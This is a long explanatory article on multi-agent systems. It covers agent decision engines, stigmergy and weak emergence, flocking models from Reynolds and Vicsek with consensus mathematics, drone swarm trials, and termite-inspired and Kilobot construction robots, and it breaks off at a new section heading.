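# Multi-agent systems: how cooperating autonomous agents produce complex group behaviour

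## Agents, decision engines and emergent behaviour

An agent is a program or robot that senses part of its surroundings, chooses its own actions and carries them out. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that affect one another through messages or shared surroundings. Examples include simulated birds, robots on a building site, trading programs on an exchange and teams of large language models (the programs behind chatbots). Engineers build such systems because some jobs are too large or too spread out for one machine. These systems are hard to understand because the group often does things that nobody programmed any agent to do and that tests of a single agent do not show.

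Research on multi-agent systems goes back to the 1980s. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) recalls that researchers started with the idea of a team of experts, each with a different skill, who together solve a problem that none could solve alone. The field later widened to cover everything that can happen when several AI systems interact. Language models have revived the original idea. Wooldridge's example is co-Scientist, a research system from Google DeepMind that has the structure researchers imagined decades ago.

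### What counts as a multi-agent system

Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act there on its own to meet its design objectives, a definition that includes thermostats. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in a survey with the same main title, require an agent to operate without direct human intervention, interact with other agents, respond in time to changes around it, and take the initiative towards a goal. They call this a weak notion of agency. The stronger notion adds concepts usually applied to humans, such as beliefs and intentions.

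The parts of an ordinary program also exchange messages, but in Wooldridge's account a multi-agent system differs in who decides whether to act on a request. In an ordinary program, a function runs whenever another component calls it. An agent can refuse a request, since a different firm with different aims may have built it. Each agent also runs on its own thread of control, so agents don't have to take turns. For example, the purchasing programs of twenty companies negotiating over the same steel form a multi-agent system, while a payroll program with twenty modules is still one program.

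The boundary between multi-agent systems and simulation is less sharp. Ecologists and economists write agent-based models, in which many simple agents follow rules, to find out what causes a pattern in nature or in a market. Engineers build multi-agent systems to perform a task. The two differ in purpose rather than mechanism, so a program written to explain how birds flock can also animate a flock in a film.

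### Four ways to choose an action

The decision engine is the part of an agent that turns what it knows into an action. Wooldridge writes perception as a function `see : S → P`, from the set of states the environment can be in to the set of things the agent can perceive. The decision is a second function, `action : P* → A`, from the whole sequence of perceptions so far to one of the actions open to the agent. The agent cannot distinguish between two states that produce the same perception. Most agents in a group perceive very little of the group, so they follow local rules, which use only what one agent can sense or learn from its neighbours.

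A problem the roboticist Luc Steels studied shows how the decision engines differ. Several vehicles must collect rock samples on a distant planet. The rocks lie in clusters in unknown places, hills block radio contact between vehicles, and the mothership sends out a signal that weakens with distance. Suppose one vehicle is carrying a rock and comes to a boulder halfway back to the mothership.

Steels's own vehicles used fixed rules, ranked by priority. A vehicle that detects an obstacle changes direction. Otherwise, if it is carrying a sample, it drops the sample if it is at the ship and drives towards the stronger signal if it is not. If it is carrying nothing and detects a sample, it picks it up. If no other rule applies, it wanders at random. At the boulder, the vehicle detects an obstacle while carrying a sample back to the ship. The obstacle rule ranks higher, so the vehicle turns. The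 rules use no memory or prediction, and choosing between them takes so little computation that engineers can wire the choice into hardware.

A planner works out a sequence of steps before acting. It needs a model of the world, a goal, and a description of the conditions each action requires and the results it produces. Belief-desire-intention agents add a rule for when to keep a goal and when to drop it. Given a map, the vehicle would search for a sequence of moves that would bring the rock to the ship, find one that goes round the boulder by way of a ridge, and set off for the ridge. Planning can find routes that reflexes would not, but the world may change while the plan is running, and there is no map of this planet. Steels called agents that reason by logic "entirely unrealistic" for the task.

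In a learned policy, the link between perception and action comes from training rather than from a programmer. The vehicle tries different actions many thousands of times, usually in simulation, and after each trial an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a neural network so that actions which led to reward become more likely. At the boulder, the network might score a left turn 0.7, a right turn 0.2 and reversing 0.1, so the vehicle turns left. Its builders may not be able to explain why left scored highest.

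A language-model agent runs a large language model in a loop with memory and tools. Software describes the situation to the model in words, including the goal, the last few steps and current observations, such as a boulder ahead or a stronger signal to the left. The model replies with the name of a tool, such as "turn left". The software runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. This engine can handle situations that no programmer listed, but it is the slowest and most expensive of the four engines, and the same prompt can produce a different reply on the next run.

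### Messages, stores and traces

Agents can send each other direct messages. Engineers in the 1990s designed formal languages for this, such as KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which labels each message as, for example, a question or a statement. Language-model agents mostly write to each other in plain English, although Wooldridge notes that two newer standards, MCP and A2A, are spreading fast. The interaction network describes which agents can observe or message which others, and two groups of identical agents can behave differently if their networks differ.

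A shared store is a place that all agents can read from and write to, such as a database, a forum or a code repository. An agent can write an entry without knowing who will read it or when. Problems usually come from timing. If two agents open the same file, then both edit and save it, the later save can overwrite the earlier one.

The third channel is the environment. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* traces the idea to the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who in 1959 sought to explain how termites rebuild a nest although each insect seems to ignore the others. He proposed that termites coordinate through the nest. A half-built structure triggers a building action in any termite that comes across it, and the resulting change to the structure triggers the next action. Grassé named this stigmergy, from the Greek for sting and work. Ants' chemical trails are another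 example.

A solitary wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and the finished form of each stage prompts it to begin the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The hole resembled the nest entrance where building normally starts. The wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, so it evidently had no plan of the whole funnel.

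Steels gave the rock collectors a trail of this kind. Each vehicle carries crumbs that others can detect. A vehicle carrying a sample home drops two crumbs as it goes, and one that finds crumbs picks up one and follows the trail outwards. A round trip that finds rock therefore leaves the trail one crumb thicker, while one that finds nothing leaves it one crumb thinner, so trails to exhausted sites disappear without any vehicle signalling that the rock has gone. According to Wooldridge, this system performed close to optimally in many situations, and losing one vehicle hardly mattered.

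### Emergence, weak and otherwise

No rule in that list describes a trail network that grows towards rich sites and withers elsewhere. This pattern is emergent behaviour, meaning that it belongs to the whole group and arises from the agents' interaction without being written into any single agent. In philosophy, "emergence" has sometimes meant that a whole has causal powers over its parts that the parts cannot account for. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic" and offers a more modest definition. In a system where a rule D updates the state of each part, usually from the states of nearby parts, a property P of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive P from D and the external conditions (the starting state plus any outside or random input), "but only by simulation".

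Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and any other live cell dies. One can tell without running the game that a square of four live cells will never change, because each has three live neighbours. The R pentomino starts with only five live cells but spreads debris across the grid. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

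So the pattern follows completely from the parts, but there is no shortcut to finding it. Bedau insists that the lack of a shortcut is a fact about the system, not about human ignorance, because even a perfect calculator would have to go through the steps, only faster. Bedau admits to having no proof that this is true of the R pentomino. The case is stronger for the Game of Life as a whole. Its patterns can be used to build a universal computer, so the undecidability of the halting problem implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary pattern will ever stabilise. Some philosophers remain unconvinced. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that a definition based on what can be derived describes knowledge rather than the world. An engineer preparing to release a fleet of robots can probably leave that question open, because the system has to be run on either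 view.

A more practical complaint is that "emergent" often means only that an observer was surprised. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère remark that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer starts debugging, whereas researchers studying a society of agents may simply record an emergent behaviour. They quote the roboticist Arkin, who asks whether the surprise comes merely from poor analysis of the parts. Their own test makes surprise an explicit criterion. The designer describes the local rules in one language, the observer describes the global behaviour in another, and the behaviour counts as emergent if the link between them is not obvious even to an observer who knows the rules.

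A robot that combines "avoid obstacles" with "seek walls" will follow a wall, and this fails the test because it is easy to predict. Simulated flocking passed in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues concede that it arguably no longer does, since computer graphics has made it familiar. Surprise is therefore a property of the observers rather than of the flock. Bedau's criterion does not depend on the observer in this way. Surprise can still serve as evidence if researchers write down what they expect before the run, as Ronald and colleagues also suggest.

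### Predicting a group and designing one

The forward problem is to predict what a group will do, given its agents' rules, their interaction network and the starting conditions. If the system is closed and has no chance events, simulation can always give its state at any particular moment. Real systems are open, and Bedau points out that predicting them exactly would require knowing every outside disturbance in advance. However, one can often find a statistical law. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a random grid in the Game of Life whether it will soon produce a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels across the grid. But running enough random grids shows that most do, and gives a fairly exact figure for the proportion.

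The inverse problem is to find individual rules that will produce a wanted group behaviour. It is usually harder than the forward problem, because without a theory the designer has to work out what group behaviour each candidate set of rules produces. Wooldridge observes that the word "emerges" suggests that nobody understands the relation between the rules and the result, which leaves the designer with a "laborious process of experimentation, trial, and error". Steels based his rules on the behaviour of ants. Another approach is to let the rules evolve.

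Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which genes determine how each agent responds to its surroundings, and agents that find more resources leave more offspring. When each agent also carried a gene for its own mutation rate, the rates fell until they clustered between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, close to the fixed rates that had produced the fittest populations in earlier runs. After the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes, mutation rates rose sharply and later came down again. Evolution had produced a good setting that no one specified, but it was good for survival in that model, which may not be what a designer wants.

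### Are teams of language models multi-agent systems?

Some researchers in the field doubt that much recent work should be called multi-agent. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues including Wooldridge (2025) argue that many language-model systems use the field's terms without its substance.

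One of their objections is that most of these systems lack asynchronous action, in which agents act without waiting for a turn. They found only 22 works that model or discuss it, at a time when one reading list for the area had more than 1,400 papers. The comparison is rough because they do not report checking all 1,400. Most systems run their models in a fixed sequence or in parallel batches. New data therefore never reach an agent before it has finished with the old, so nobody learns whether the system could handle that.

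Another gap is that developers train language models to answer users, not to negotiate or compete with other models. Cooperation tends to come from prompts or from an orchestrator, a controlling program that passes one model's output to the next. La Malfa and colleagues add that many such systems amount to a majority vote, and cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures to misalignment or poor coordination between agents. By the textbook test of who decides whether to act, a pipeline whose models run whenever the orchestrator calls them looks more like one program in several parts than a group of agents.

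Their last objection is that, of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in these systems, only a few define a way to measure it. In the rest, researchers run the system and describe whatever looks interesting. This seems the most serious of the objections, because a language model has already learned so much from its training text. If simulated townspeople hold an election, the cause may be their interaction or the countless elections described in that text. Researchers can't tell which without a comparison, such as running the same model alone.

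The critics themselves set out several replies to their argument. Orchestrators may be enough for most commercial work. Biologists recognised flocks and ant colonies by watching them, without a benchmark. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues that social training is one design choice among others, and that influence and information spread through a group of models whatever their training. That is a good reason to study these groups, but it does not supply the missing measurements. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) now separates teams with assigned roles from open-ended groups, and recommends examining claims of emergence critically. The critics' counts stop in spring 2025 and so exclude systems built since then.

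### Five questions for any system

The same five questions apply to a flock of simulated birds and to a thousand language models. First, how do the agents decide what to do? Their decision engine determines how far anyone can predict their behaviour. Second, how do they communicate, and over what network? Third, what behaviour emerged from the group, beyond what someone programmed into an agent or what one agent would have done alone? Fourth, was that behaviour predictable, and if so, from theory, from simulation or only with hindsight? Fifth, what could be changed to steer it: the agents' rules, the channels between them, the environment or a few members of the group?

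## Flocks: agents that follow their neighbours

Flocking needs only the simplest decision engine, a few fixed rules. In the original models, agents send no messages but observe their neighbours' positions and directions of travel. Only nearby agents count as neighbours, so the interaction network changes as agents move.

### Reynolds's three rules

In the 1980s, an animator who wanted a flock of birds on screen had to script the path of every bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", the same short program instead and left the flock to form by itself. A boid follows three rules, which later writers call separation, alignment and cohesion. In order of priority, they are:

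1. Separation: avoid colliding with nearby boids.
2. Alignment: match their speed and direction.
3. Cohesion: stay close to them by steering towards their centre.

Cohesion turns a boid at the edge of a group inwards because all its neighbours are on one side, whereas a boid deep inside has neighbours all round it, and their pulls nearly cancel. Separation sets a minimum gap, and alignment preserves it, because boids with the same velocity neither approach each other nor drift apart. Boids released close together soon head in roughly the same direction. The flock can split at an obstacle, since each boid stays with its nearest companions wherever the rest go.

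Each rule produces an acceleration in some direction, and these accelerations may conflict. Averaging them can cause a collision. In a grid of city streets, for example, north and east may both be safe while northeast leads into a building. Reynolds's program therefore applies the accelerations in order of priority until it reaches the boid's maximum acceleration, with avoiding a wall ranked above cohesion.

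In an earlier version, each boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, so widely scattered boids all converged on one point at once. The motion looked like flocking only when Reynolds limited each boid's view to its neighbours and made a neighbour's influence fall with the square of its distance.

The program is deterministic after a random start, so the same start always produces the same flight. Reynolds still could not predict the flight from the rules, and described spending a lot of time on "uncooperative flocks". To direct the flocks, Reynolds added a "migratory urge", a pull towards a target that the animator moves around the scene.

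### Noise, density and common motion

In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only the alignment rule and added random error. Their agents are N points moving at a constant speed v on a square. The opposite edges of the square join, so a point that leaves on the right comes back on the left. At each step an agent takes the average direction of all agents within a radius r, itself included, and adds an error:

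`θ_i(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩_r + Δθ`

The program draws Δθ at random between −η/2 and η/2, so η is the amount of noise. To measure order, Vicsek and colleagues added up all the velocities and divided the length of the result by N times v:

`v_a = |v_1 + v_2 + … + v_N| / (N v)`

This is close to 0 when the agents move in random directions and close to 1 when they all move the same way.

With 300 agents, a square 25 radii wide and noise of 0.1 (an error of at most 3 degrees), the agents formed separate groups that moved in different directions. With the same noise in a square 5 radii wide, they all ended up moving in the same direction. When the error could reach 57 degrees, in a square 7 radii wide, the agents moved at random with only some correlation. Vicsek and colleagues also lowered the noise gradually at a fixed density. The measure v_a stayed near zero until the noise fell to a critical value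 η_c, then rose roughly as (η_c − η) to the power 0.45. Raising the density at fixed noise had a similar effect. The rule favours no direction, so the common heading comes from chance and the agents' interactions.

Physicists call such a change a phase transition and compare it with a magnet, in which noise corresponds to temperature. The comparison is limited because, as *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) explains, a theorem rules out this kind of order in flat systems at equilibrium whose parts interact only with their neighbours. The theorem does not apply to Vicsek's agents because their movement carries their influence far beyond one radius.

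Researchers have disagreed about whether order appears gradually or suddenly. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* describes low-speed simulations of up to 131,044 agents in which the change stayed gradual. However, *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* analyses two simplified models and finds that the answer depends on how the noise enters. Knowing the rule and the amount of noise is therefore not enough for a designer to tell whether a flock would lose its order gradually or suddenly.

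### Why averaging leads to agreement

To see why alignment works at all, it helps to drop the noise and let each agent i hold a number x_i, such as a heading. If the agent has n_i neighbours, the average of its own number and theirs is

`(x_i + Σ x_j) / (1 + n_i) = x_i + [1 / (1 + n_i)] × Σ (x_j − x_i)`

where the sums run over the neighbours j. Taking the average therefore means moving a fraction of each difference towards the neighbours. Replacing that fraction with a fixed step e gives the standard averaging rule:

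`x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + e × Σ (x_j(t) − x_i(t))`

If every link works in both directions, agent j loses whatever agent i gains from it, so the total of all the agents' values never changes. If the agents come to agree, they must therefore agree on the average of their starting values. This is one form of consensus, which Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006) describe as agreement on a quantity that depends on the state of all the agents. Names cannot be averaged, so language models that have to settle on one name must reach consensus in another way.

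The speed of agreement depends on the network, and the graph Laplacian shows how. This is a table L with one row and one column for each agent. The diagonal holds each agent's number of neighbours, and the other entries are −1 for a linked pair and 0 for an unlinked pair. For four agents in a line it is

```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

The averaging rule for all agents at once is `x(t+1) = (I − eL) x(t)`, where I is the identity matrix. Any set of starting values is a sum of fixed patterns, the eigenvectors of L. Each step multiplies a pattern by 1 − eλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The pattern in which all agents hold the same value has λ = 0, so it stays the same. In a connected network, every other pattern is a disagreement with λ above zero, and for a small enough e the one with the smallest λ fades most slowly. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L therefore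 sets the speed of agreement. If the network has two unlinked parts, this eigenvalue is also 0 and the difference between the parts never fades.

Suppose four agents are linked in a line, with a step size of e = 0.25. The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414, so the slowest-shrinking disagreement is multiplied by about 0.854 at each step. Linking the two end agents turns the line into a ring, which changes the eigenvalues to 0, 2, 2 and 4 and lowers the factor to 0.5.

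| Step | Line | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 0, 10, 20, 30 |
| 1 | 2.5, 10, 20, 27.5 | 10, 10, 20, 20 |
| 2 | 4.4, 10.6, 19.4, 25.6 | 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 17.5 |
| 3 | 5.9, 11.3, 18.8, 24.1 | 13.8, 13.8, 16.3, 16.3 |

Both groups approach 15. The gap between the highest and lowest values falls below 1 after 5 steps in the ring and 22 in the line.

Delay can reverse the ring's advantage. If the agents act on differences that are one step old, a disagreement fades only if eλ is less than 1. The line still settles, because its largest value of eλ is 0.854. The ring's largest value is exactly 1, so its agents never settle. Agents 1 and 3 end up swinging together between 10 and 20, while agents 2 and 4 swing the opposite way. Halving e lets the ring settle, but the agents then correct their differences in smaller steps.

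### Networks that change

A flock's network keeps changing. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved that all headings can still converge to a common one. This happens if time can be divided into consecutive intervals, none longer than some fixed limit, so that the links that occur during each interval together connect all the agents. The network may be disconnected at every moment. For example, if agent B meets agent A on odd steps and agent C on even steps, all three still end up with the same heading.

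The proof treats each step as a matrix that replaces every heading with a weighted average. The product of the matrices for one interval would, if applied repeatedly, bring all the headings to the same value. An older theorem about long products of such matrices then shows that the whole sequence converges, even though the matrices keep changing.

Jadbabaie and colleagues also added a leader that never changes its heading. If the other agents are linked to it often enough, directly or through one another, they all adopt its heading. The followers do not need to identify the leader, since they average its heading with those of their other neighbours.

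The theorem leaves out the noise in Vicsek's model. It also averages headings as plain numbers, so 350 degrees and 10 degrees give 180, whereas Vicsek's formula gives 0. More importantly, it assumes the agents keep meeting. Jadbabaie and colleagues did not derive the links from the agents' positions, because that would have made the analysis too difficult, but in a real flock the headings determine which agents stay within range of each other.

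### Why flocks break up

In *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, Olfati-Saber (2004) combined Reynolds's three rules in one equation. Each agent accelerates towards neighbours beyond a set distance, accelerates away from closer ones, and matches its neighbours' velocities. In a simulation, 40 agents that started at random broke into nine small flocks and three single agents, which kept moving apart.

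The rules still worked inside each fragment, but they act only within a limited range, so once two groups have drifted out of range, nothing brings them back together. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian has then dropped to zero. According to Olfati-Saber, fragmentation is the usual outcome for more than about ten agents unless their starting positions and velocities are unusually favourable. Confinement gave earlier models some protection. Vicsek's agents could not leave their square, and Reynolds reported that small flocks eventually merged if they were confined to one region.

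Olfati-Saber's remedy was a common goal, much like Reynolds's migratory urge. Each agent also accelerates towards a shared target point and tries to match the target's velocity:

`u_i = −c1 (q_i − q_r) − c2 (p_i − p_r)`

Here u_i is the added acceleration, q_i and p_i are the agent's position and velocity, q_r and p_r are those of the target, and c1 and c2 set the strength of the pull. With this term, 150 agents that started in many disconnected groups formed one flock in under four seconds of simulated time and stayed together.

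Olfati-Saber proved that the goal keeps the agents within a bounded region and makes their velocities match. The 2004 paper presented simulations supporting the conjecture that the agents will also form a single connected network, but did not prove it. Olfati-Saber concludes that "flocks need no leaders", since every agent can carry its own copy of the target. But the designer must give every agent that target, so the flock's cohesion is partly programmed rather than emergent.

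### How a few informed agents guide the rest

*Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2005) showed in simulation that a goal known to only some agents may be enough to guide the group. Each agent turns away from any neighbour closer than one body length. Otherwise it moves towards neighbours within six body lengths and aligns with them. An informed agent adds its preferred direction, weighted by ω, to the direction given by these rules. The other agents have no preferred direction and cannot tell which agents are informed.

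Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed agents to reach a given accuracy. Couzin and colleagues also varied the weight ω in groups of 50 with 1, 5, 10 or 25 informed agents. The weight mattered most when there were five informed agents, or 10% of the group. A higher weight made the group's course more accurate but also made the group more likely to split, because the informed agents pulled away from the rest. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which about 5% of the bees in a honeybee swarm guided it to a new nest.

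They then had the informed agents disagree, with five in a group of 100 preferring one direction and five another. The group took the average if the two directions were close, and one of the two at random if they were far apart. When the directions were far enough apart, adding a sixth agent to one side was enough for the group to follow the majority, even though no agent knew which side was larger.

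This is an easy way to steer a flock, but it also lets a few agents mislead the group. In another experiment with two equal subsets, the group favoured the one whose members had less error in their preferred directions, so agents with scattered errors tend to have less influence. A few agents that all preferred the same wrong direction would not have this disadvantage, since the followers cannot check whether the direction is right.

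### From simulated flocks to drones

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, flew 30 quadcopters outdoors in a bounded area with obstacles. Each drone computed its own movements from its own sensors and from data its neighbours sent. Companies had already flown more than 1,000 drones in shows, but those drones followed preset paths or were centrally controlled. The same Budapest team had earlier flown ten drones, but they oscillated when flying in a closed area, and the control method did not work above 4 metres a second. By 2018, the team could fly 30 drones at 8 metres a second.

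The main obstacle was what they call the reality gap. Flocks that are stable in an ideal simulation tend to oscillate once delays, measurement errors and acceleration limits are introduced. A drone that receives late data about a neighbour's turn may respond to a position the neighbour has already left. The new rule therefore allowed for braking. Drones close together had to match velocities almost exactly, while distant ones could differ more because they had room to slow down.

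This left many settings to choose, and the team used artificial evolution to find good ones. For each flocking speed, a computer tested 15,000 combinations of settings, each in a ten-minute simulation of 100 drones with a one-second communication delay and substantial noise. It scored each flock from 0 to 1 on collisions, speed, alignment and staying together. The best settings scored 0.92 at 4 metres a second and 0.80 at 8. In 100 repeat runs the averages fell to about 0.81 and 0.73, with occasional collisions, so the team increased the spacing by hand for the real flights. Gentle repulsion that began at a distance worked better than the strong short-range repulsion the designers had expected.

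Drone swarms can behave differently outdoors than in simulation. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten drones that each responded to only two neighbours. They kept the attraction between drones fixed and varied the strength of alignment. In simulation, the swarm was most changeable at strengths between 0.05 and 0.075, and its order had levelled off by 0.1. Outdoors, the swarm changed from disorder to common motion between 0.1 and 0.2. A designer who chose 0.1 based on the simulation would therefore have had a real swarm close to disorder.

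Verdoucq and colleagues attribute most of this shift to their simplified model of how a drone flies. They blame communication delay, transmission errors and wind for the greater scatter in the field measurements. Simulated swarms of 20 also needed much stronger alignment than swarms of ten. The swarm reacts most strongly to a disturbance when it operates near the transition. When another drone intruded, the swarm turned quickly, spread out and recovered its alignment within seconds. An operator could therefore weaken alignment to make the swarm more responsive, or strengthen it for steady travel.

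Two trials from 2026 provide less evidence about outdoor flocking without central control. *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) reports flights of five drones over a football field in Toulouse, at up to 2.5 metres a second. The method needs data only from each drone's two closest neighbours, but a single ground computer did all the calculations, and the team did not study the effect of delay. In *SwarmNxt* (2026), six drones flew between random points on a circle 5.6 metres across, planning their paths 1.2 seconds ahead. They had no collisions in about two hours of cumulative flight, despite communication delay and the loss of 0.2% of data packets. The planners used a safety radius of 0.45 metres to allow for tracking errors, and there were no obstacles.

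*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports outdoor tests of message delay among eight vehicles. The vehicles broadcast the regions they could reach, so that each could check for possible collisions, and logged how long the broadcasts took. Cheap, low-power radios make this possible without a central station, but their message losses and delays are hard to predict without field data. The tests also showed that a component in a single vehicle can affect the timing of the whole swarm.

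## Robots that build a structure without a foreman

The designers of drone flocks adjusted known rules until the group flew well. Construction robots have less room for error, because one misplaced brick can block all further work. Two Harvard systems from 2014 solved the inverse problem of finding rules for the individual robot that make the group build a requested shape, though only for a limited class of shapes. In both, the designers proved that a group following the rules would complete the shape.

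### From a target structure to traffic rules

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) presents TERMES, a team of small climbing robots that stack square bricks. The robots detect one another by ultrasound to avoid collisions but exchange no messages about the work. Each robot decides what to do based on the bricks around it, a form of coordination called stigmergy.

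A TERMES robot carries one brick at a time. It can climb or descend a step one brick high, can place a brick only at the level where it is standing, and cannot force a brick into a slot between two others. If the robots added bricks wherever the plan had room, they would soon create steps too high to climb or gaps they could not fill.

Before work starts, a program called a compiler turns the target structure into a map of the site from above. Each square of the map gives the final height of the stack of bricks there, and arrows between neighbouring squares make every route one-way. The compiler tries an arrow, extends it to the end of the row, and backtracks if the arrows form a loop or leave a square with no climbable way in or out. It may find that no valid map exists, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the number of squares. The map works like a traffic code,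 a simple case of what researchers call a social law. It does not specify which robot places which brick, or when.

Every robot receives the same map and runs the same program. It fetches a brick, follows the edge of the structure to a "seed" brick that marks the entrance, climbs on and follows the arrows, counting squares to keep track of its position. On a square that is still below its final height, the robot may add its brick if two conditions hold:

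1. Every square with an arrow leading into this one is either higher than it or finished.
2. Every square that this one's arrows lead to is at the same height as it. The rule makes an exception if their final heights differ by more than one brick, because no robot will ever walk between them.

The robot then moves to the next square and places the brick on the one it has just left.

### A staircase of nine bricks

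Suppose the target is a staircase that goes up and then down across five squares in a line, with final heights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The seed brick is already on square A.

| Brick added | Square | Heights of A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | B | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | C | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | B | 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | D | 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 5 | C | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| 6 | E | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
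| 7 | D | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 8 | C | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |

The robot carrying brick 2 first reaches B, which still needs a brick. Placing the brick there would leave a two-brick drop to C, which condition 2 forbids. The robot goes on to C, where both conditions hold. Once C has a brick, the next robot can raise B. Without condition 1, a robot could place a brick on D while C was empty, leaving a gap between two bricks.

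On a single path like this one, the order is the same in every run. Where a path branches, each robot picks a branch at random, so the order varies between runs but the final structure is the same.

### Why the work never reaches a dead end

Each permitted brick leaves a step of at most one brick on all their routes, so the robots can always keep moving. But the rules might still forbid every further brick before the structure is complete.

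Suppose this has happened. Then every unfinished square has a neighbour that blocks it. Werfel and colleagues prove from the two conditions that the blocking neighbour is also unfinished, and that it is either a lower square just ahead or an equally high square just behind. A chain that starts at any blocked square and moves from each square to its blocking neighbour never rises in height. It could return to an earlier square only by staying at one height and running backwards along the arrows in a loop, and the compiler has excluded loops. The chain must therefore end at an unfinished square that nothing blocks, which contradicts the assumption. After brick 5 in the example, D blocks C and E blocks D, but nothing blocks E, so brick 6 goes there.

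The argument still holds with more robots, because each check involves only a square and its immediate neighbours, and the robots keep far enough apart that no two work on the same neighbourhood at once. A person can even add or remove bricks during the work, provided the robots could have built the result by following the rules.

The final shape can therefore be predicted from theory, without simulation. Because every robot carries a map of the shape, it is not emergent in the strict sense, but the order of the work and its division among the robots do emerge.

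### Limits of the method and of the hardware

*Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots* (Petersen, 2014) lists what TERMES cannot build. Square bricks rule out curves, and every brick needs a stack beneath it, which rules out roofs and overhangs. Robots cannot carry bricks along a narrow passage beside a high wall. They must also be able to reach every square from the edge of the structure and return to the edge without climbing or descending more than one brick at a time, so a tower must have stairs. *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011) describes how robots that can also remove bricks can build a tower without permanent stairs. In a simulation, ten robots built a tower with a temporary staircase and then removed the staircase.

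The proof also assumes that every robot follows its program correctly, but real robots sometimes fail to. In one test, a single robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours. It picked up a brick successfully in all 36 attempts but placed only 27 of 30 correctly. Werfel and colleagues had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it six times (Petersen counts seven), for reasons that included a dusty sensor and a fall from the structure. In another trial, three robots built an eight-brick trident in 31 minutes without an error, but each worked on a separate branch.

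If a robot falls off, the others can walk round it. But a badly placed brick that creates a cliff stops all work further along that path, and these robots cannot remove it.

### A thousand robots that form a shape

Nagpal's laboratory also tried to make a much larger group reliable. Its Kilobots are cheap robots about three centimetres wide that slide across a table on vibration motors. They send messages up to 10 centimetres by reflecting infrared light off the table. A robot can estimate a neighbour's distance from the strength of the signal, but not its direction. All the robots start in a tightly packed group with the same program and the same picture of the target shape, and a user places four seed robots next to them. The program combines three behaviours:

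- Gradient formation: the seeds send out a number that increases by one each time a robot passes it on, so each robot learns roughly how far it is from the seeds. By comparing numbers with its neighbours, a robot can also tell whether it is on the outer edge of the group.
- Edge-following: a robot on the outer edge moves round the others by keeping a steady distance from them. Only a random few start at any one time, to avoid congestion.
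- Localisation: robots that know their coordinates broadcast them. One distance places a newcomer somewhere on a circle, a second leaves two possible points, and a third, from a robot not in line with the other two, settles which is right.

A moving robot compares its coordinates with the picture. Once inside the shape, it continues along the edge until it is about to leave the shape or is next to a stopped robot with the same gradient number. It then stops for good, and the shape fills up layer by layer. The designers proved that this works for a large class of shapes without holes. *A Centralized Planning and Distributed Execution Method for Shape Filling* (2025) describes a later method that can also form shapes with holes, and includes a proof of correctness and simulation results.

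The full swarm of 1,024 robots formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours. In these runs and 11 smaller ones, the robots completed the shape without human help. Small errors in position built up, so the shapes were recognisable but had some warping and gaps. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, they packed together differently each time.

At this scale, rare faults happen routinely. A robot with a dead motor can block everyone behind it, and one that another robot has pushed will broadcast false coordinates. Neither robot can sense its own fault, but both faults cause recognisable changes in the distances between neighbours. A stuck robot can then restart its motors or signal the others to go round it, and a pushed robot can recalculate its position. The team found this mutual checking essential.

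Some of the robots' behaviour surprised the researchers. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots. Passing robots also knocked into the waiting group and gave it sharp edges, which caused more collisions and even sharper edges. This behaviour was fully emergent, and idealised models of robot swarms do not predict it.

### Searching for rules instead of proving them

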